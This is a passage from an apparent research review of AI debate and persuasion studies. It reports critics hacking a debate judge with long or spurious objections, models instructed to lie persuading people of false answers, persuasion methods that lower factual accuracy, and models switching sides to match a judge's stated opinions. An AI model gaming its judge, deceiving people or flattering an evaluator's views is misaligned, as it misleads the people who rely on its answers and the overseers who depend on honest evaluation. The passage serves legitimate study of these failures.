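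The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long responses. In early trials without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and concluded that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. The limit has a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

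The reward affected the models' behavior more than their instructions did. A critic told to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and instead found fault with skipped steps or ambiguous wording, just as it did when told to attack. Training also overrode the solver's instruction to give wrong answers, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a false solution.

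When the judge compared two solutions without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Double consultancy had worked well with models that Arnesen and colleagues had already trained, but a comparison may offer little protection when it is the training signal. The setups also differ because two solutions to a mathematics problem can share the same wrong answer, while two consultants always disagree.

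Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a more troubling result from a similar design in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, and Wells and colleagues had limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The two experiments also used different models and data, so it isn't clear which difference explains the worse outcome.

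In a final experiment in the Google DeepMind study, the researchers froze the solver and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model learned to recognise the truth much more easily than to persuade this judge of it, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge tended not to change its verdict.

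## Studies of whether language models persuade better with the truth

Making debaters more persuasive helps a judge only if their persuasiveness increases more when they argue for true answers than when they argue for false ones. This happened in Khan and colleagues' study, but there each debater faced an opponent, the judge could not read the story being debated, and quotations from it were verified. In studies that lack some or all of these conditions, arguing for the truth has been a less reliable advantage.

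### Persuading people of wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether language models persuade people better with the truth when no opponent argues the other side. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, all with known answers, and got about half of them right. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool.

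Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the models' instructions allowed them to lie.

In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about a question the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded participants 76% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 82% of the time when arguing for a false one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% after it, which matches the accuracy formula for consultancy, ½ + ½ × (0.76 − 0.82) = 47%. The second experiment found no truth advantage in the last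 conversation either.

Models persuaded better with true answers when people started out more confident. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which a model disagreed with the participant and its track record couldn't explain the result. The models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The table shows the chance of changing someone's mind, as estimated by the statistical model Jones and colleagues fitted to these data.

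| Participant's first answer | Adviser argues for | Participant 50% confident | Participant 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The truth | 83% | 77% |
| Right | A falsehood | 82% | 60% |

The persuasive advantage of truth comes mostly from people who already know the right answer and won't give it up. At 50% confidence, it nearly disappears. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their knowledge, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

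Part of the advantage may also come from models conceding, which they did in 8% of conversations in which they had to defend a false answer but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. When the researchers excluded the 12 concessions in the pooled sample, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), although the link with confidence became stronger. Excluding concessions may understate the advantage, since a model may concede because the participant has argued well.

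The advantage of true answers also seems to depend on conversation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. Among people who disagreed with the adviser and received no feedback, this message worked 25% of the time with true answers and 32% with false ones. A conversation worked 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. A false answer may be harder to defend when someone can ask questions about it.

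In the second experiment, participants didn't learn the correct answers after each conversation, and they did not use what they noticed to judge the adviser. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row won the last conversation 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. In the first experiment, where participants did learn the answers, the figures were 61% and 95%.

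### Stronger persuaders and the truth

Most of these experiments test whether a truth advantage exists, but the premise is about whether that advantage grows with persuasiveness. The fourth experiment comes closest to testing this because GPT-5 was a much stronger persuader than the human advisers. Participants started at 50% accuracy by design. The last column uses the same formula as before.

| Adviser | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Implied accuracy afterwards |
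|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 57.5% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 66% |

GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers when arguing for both true and false answers, but people who talked to another person ended up more accurate. GPT-5's Elo lead over the human advisers was about 112 points with true answers and 215 with false ones. Khan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in debate and a similar one in consultancy.

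The evidence is weak, however, because the difference between the two truth advantages was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27) and people differ from GPT-5 in more than persuasiveness. Some of the human advisers barely tried to defend false answers. They conceded in 6.4% of their conversations, while GPT-5 never did.

The human advisers succeeded about as often when they argued against their own first answer (48%) as when they argued for it (50%), but the truth mattered much more when they argued against it. In that case they succeeded 74% of the time with true answers and 26% with false ones, compared with 56% and 43% when they defended their own answer. They did worst with false answers they had rejected, perhaps because it was hard to argue for a claim they believed was false. If language models have a similar weakness, their advantage when arguing for the truth may depend on what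 they believe, and it would then disappear whenever a model is confidently mistaken.

### Belief without a correct answer

A capable model would usually give the true answer if asked, so most experiments can't separate the effect of an answer being true from the effect of the model believing it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* separates the two by using questions with no correct answer. Most are moral dilemmas, such as whether a student should search the internet during an online exam, and some are matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

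The researchers first asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to take a side on 300 questions. They asked each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed sides, leaving 145. A model can repeat an answer without believing it, and the researchers describe their method as relatively weak.

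Every model then debated every other over three rounds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the side they had already taken. They also won more often with that side in consultancy, where they had no opponent.

This supports the idea that sincere arguments are more persuasive, but not that the advantage grows with skill. In the debates where the two sides took turns, o3 was by far the strongest debater and Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the two weakest, yet both had fairly small gaps between their two ratings. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had larger gaps. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but given Khan and colleagues' result, one would expect o3 to have the largest gap.

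The judge's own views may also explain some of the effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were debating. The researchers took this as a sign that its prior beliefs played a large part in its decisions. They didn't measure those beliefs, but a judge trained similarly to the debaters probably shares many of their opinions. A debater arguing against cheating would then be defending both its own view and the judge's. An experiment with only one judge model can't separate the advantage of arguing for one's own view from the advantage of agreeing with the judge.

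A separate test of argument quality gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of arguments in which one model had argued both for and against its own view on a question. Without being told which was which, GPT-5-chat more often preferred the argument against the writer's own view for clarity, relevance and use of evidence (*p* < 0.0001 for each). The researchers suggest that lying takes effort, which leads people to produce longer and more elaborate stories, but they aren't sure this applies to language models.

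The two results can both be true because they measure different things. The debate judge decided which side was right, while GPT-5-chat rated arguments one pair at a time and could ignore which side it agreed with. So if a model selects arguments by scoring drafts for general quality, it might favour the side the debater doesn't believe, even if that side usually loses the debate.

### More claims and less accurate ones

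The largest experiments on persuasion concern politics, where there is often no correct answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

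The models argued without an opponent, and the participants were the only judges. To measure truth, a language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The experiments can show whether methods that make a model more persuasive also make its claims less accurate, but not whether people moved towards the truth.

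| Change to the model | Change in persuasion, in points | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power, with the same later training | +1.83 | Higher |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | Lower in the most persuasive models (GPT-4o: 62%, against 78% with other instructions) |
| A reward model picks the best of at least 12 replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 points |
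| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 points |

The method in the third row is close to best-of-N. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among candidates. The chosen replies were more persuasive and slightly less accurate. The gain in persuasiveness was much smaller for commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to leave much choice. GPT-4-Turbo had also gained less from selection in the tournament than weaker models.

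Larger models, by contrast, were both more persuasive and more accurate when their later training was the same. So the effect on accuracy depends on how a model becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues' debaters differed mainly in their base models and only partly in selection. These results suggest that differences in base models are more likely to favour the truth than differences in selection.

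The models seem to have persuaded people by making more claims, not by making false ones. When told to use fabricated information, a Llama model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and selection, a model made 22.1 factual claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, up from about 5 and 1.

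Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found the same pattern when they compared newer models with skilled people. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its lead over debaters who had by then trained against it.

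Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between groups, so they don't show that adding claims makes a persuader more persuasive. Listeners were poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

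### What would carry over to debate

The advantage from making many claims would carry over least, because Khan and colleagues limit each argument to 150 words and both debaters in self-play can make equally many claims. But a debater can still pack claims more tightly. By Hackenburg and colleagues' averages, the unrestricted models made about one claim every 52 words and the restricted model about one every 29. At the restricted model's rate, a debater with 450 words could make about 15 claims. An opponent with the same word limit may not have room to answer them all, since rebutting a claim often takes more words than making it.

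Verified quotations would remove some kinds of falsehood. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models that had to defend a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations. Persuaders of either kind misled people without saying anything false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, so a tool that exposed every false statement would have caught nearly all the deception. The quote tool doesn't expose every false statement, and it gives a dishonest debater a reason to mislead with real quotations, as in the debate about Teena.

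Even so, quotations may explain why arguing for the truth was a bigger advantage in Khan and colleagues' consultancies than in Jones and colleagues' conversations. Both had one adviser and a listener who was unsure of the answer. Khan and colleagues' human judges were far more likely to accept correct consultants than incorrect ones, whereas unsure participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. The judges had verified quotations, but they had also been trained and selected, and they read much longer arguments. Either of these other differences could account for some of the gap.

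In one-sided conversations, people resisted a false claim mainly when they already knew better. In a debate, an opponent could tell unsure listeners what is wrong with the claim. This fits the studies of human judges, in which debate helped mostly by keeping people from giving up right answers. But the opponent has to know the flaw and the judge has to follow the explanation, and neither is certain on questions without a text to quote. Jones and colleagues recommend trying Khan and colleagues' debate format on factual questions like their own, which would directly test whether an opponent helps in this way.

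Selecting for persuasion could still make debaters' claims less accurate, as it did in the political conversations, if neither the opponent nor the judge catches the false ones.

Before some of the debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the researchers let a model pick its side and described a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's own. The models often switched to the side that the judge would like, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so the prospect of an opponent didn't reliably keep models to their own views. This finding matters most for debates in which the models choose their own answers, as in Irving and colleagues' original proposal. If both debaters chose the answer that the judge already favoured, nobody would argue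 for the other one. Khan and colleagues prevented this by assigning opposing answers.
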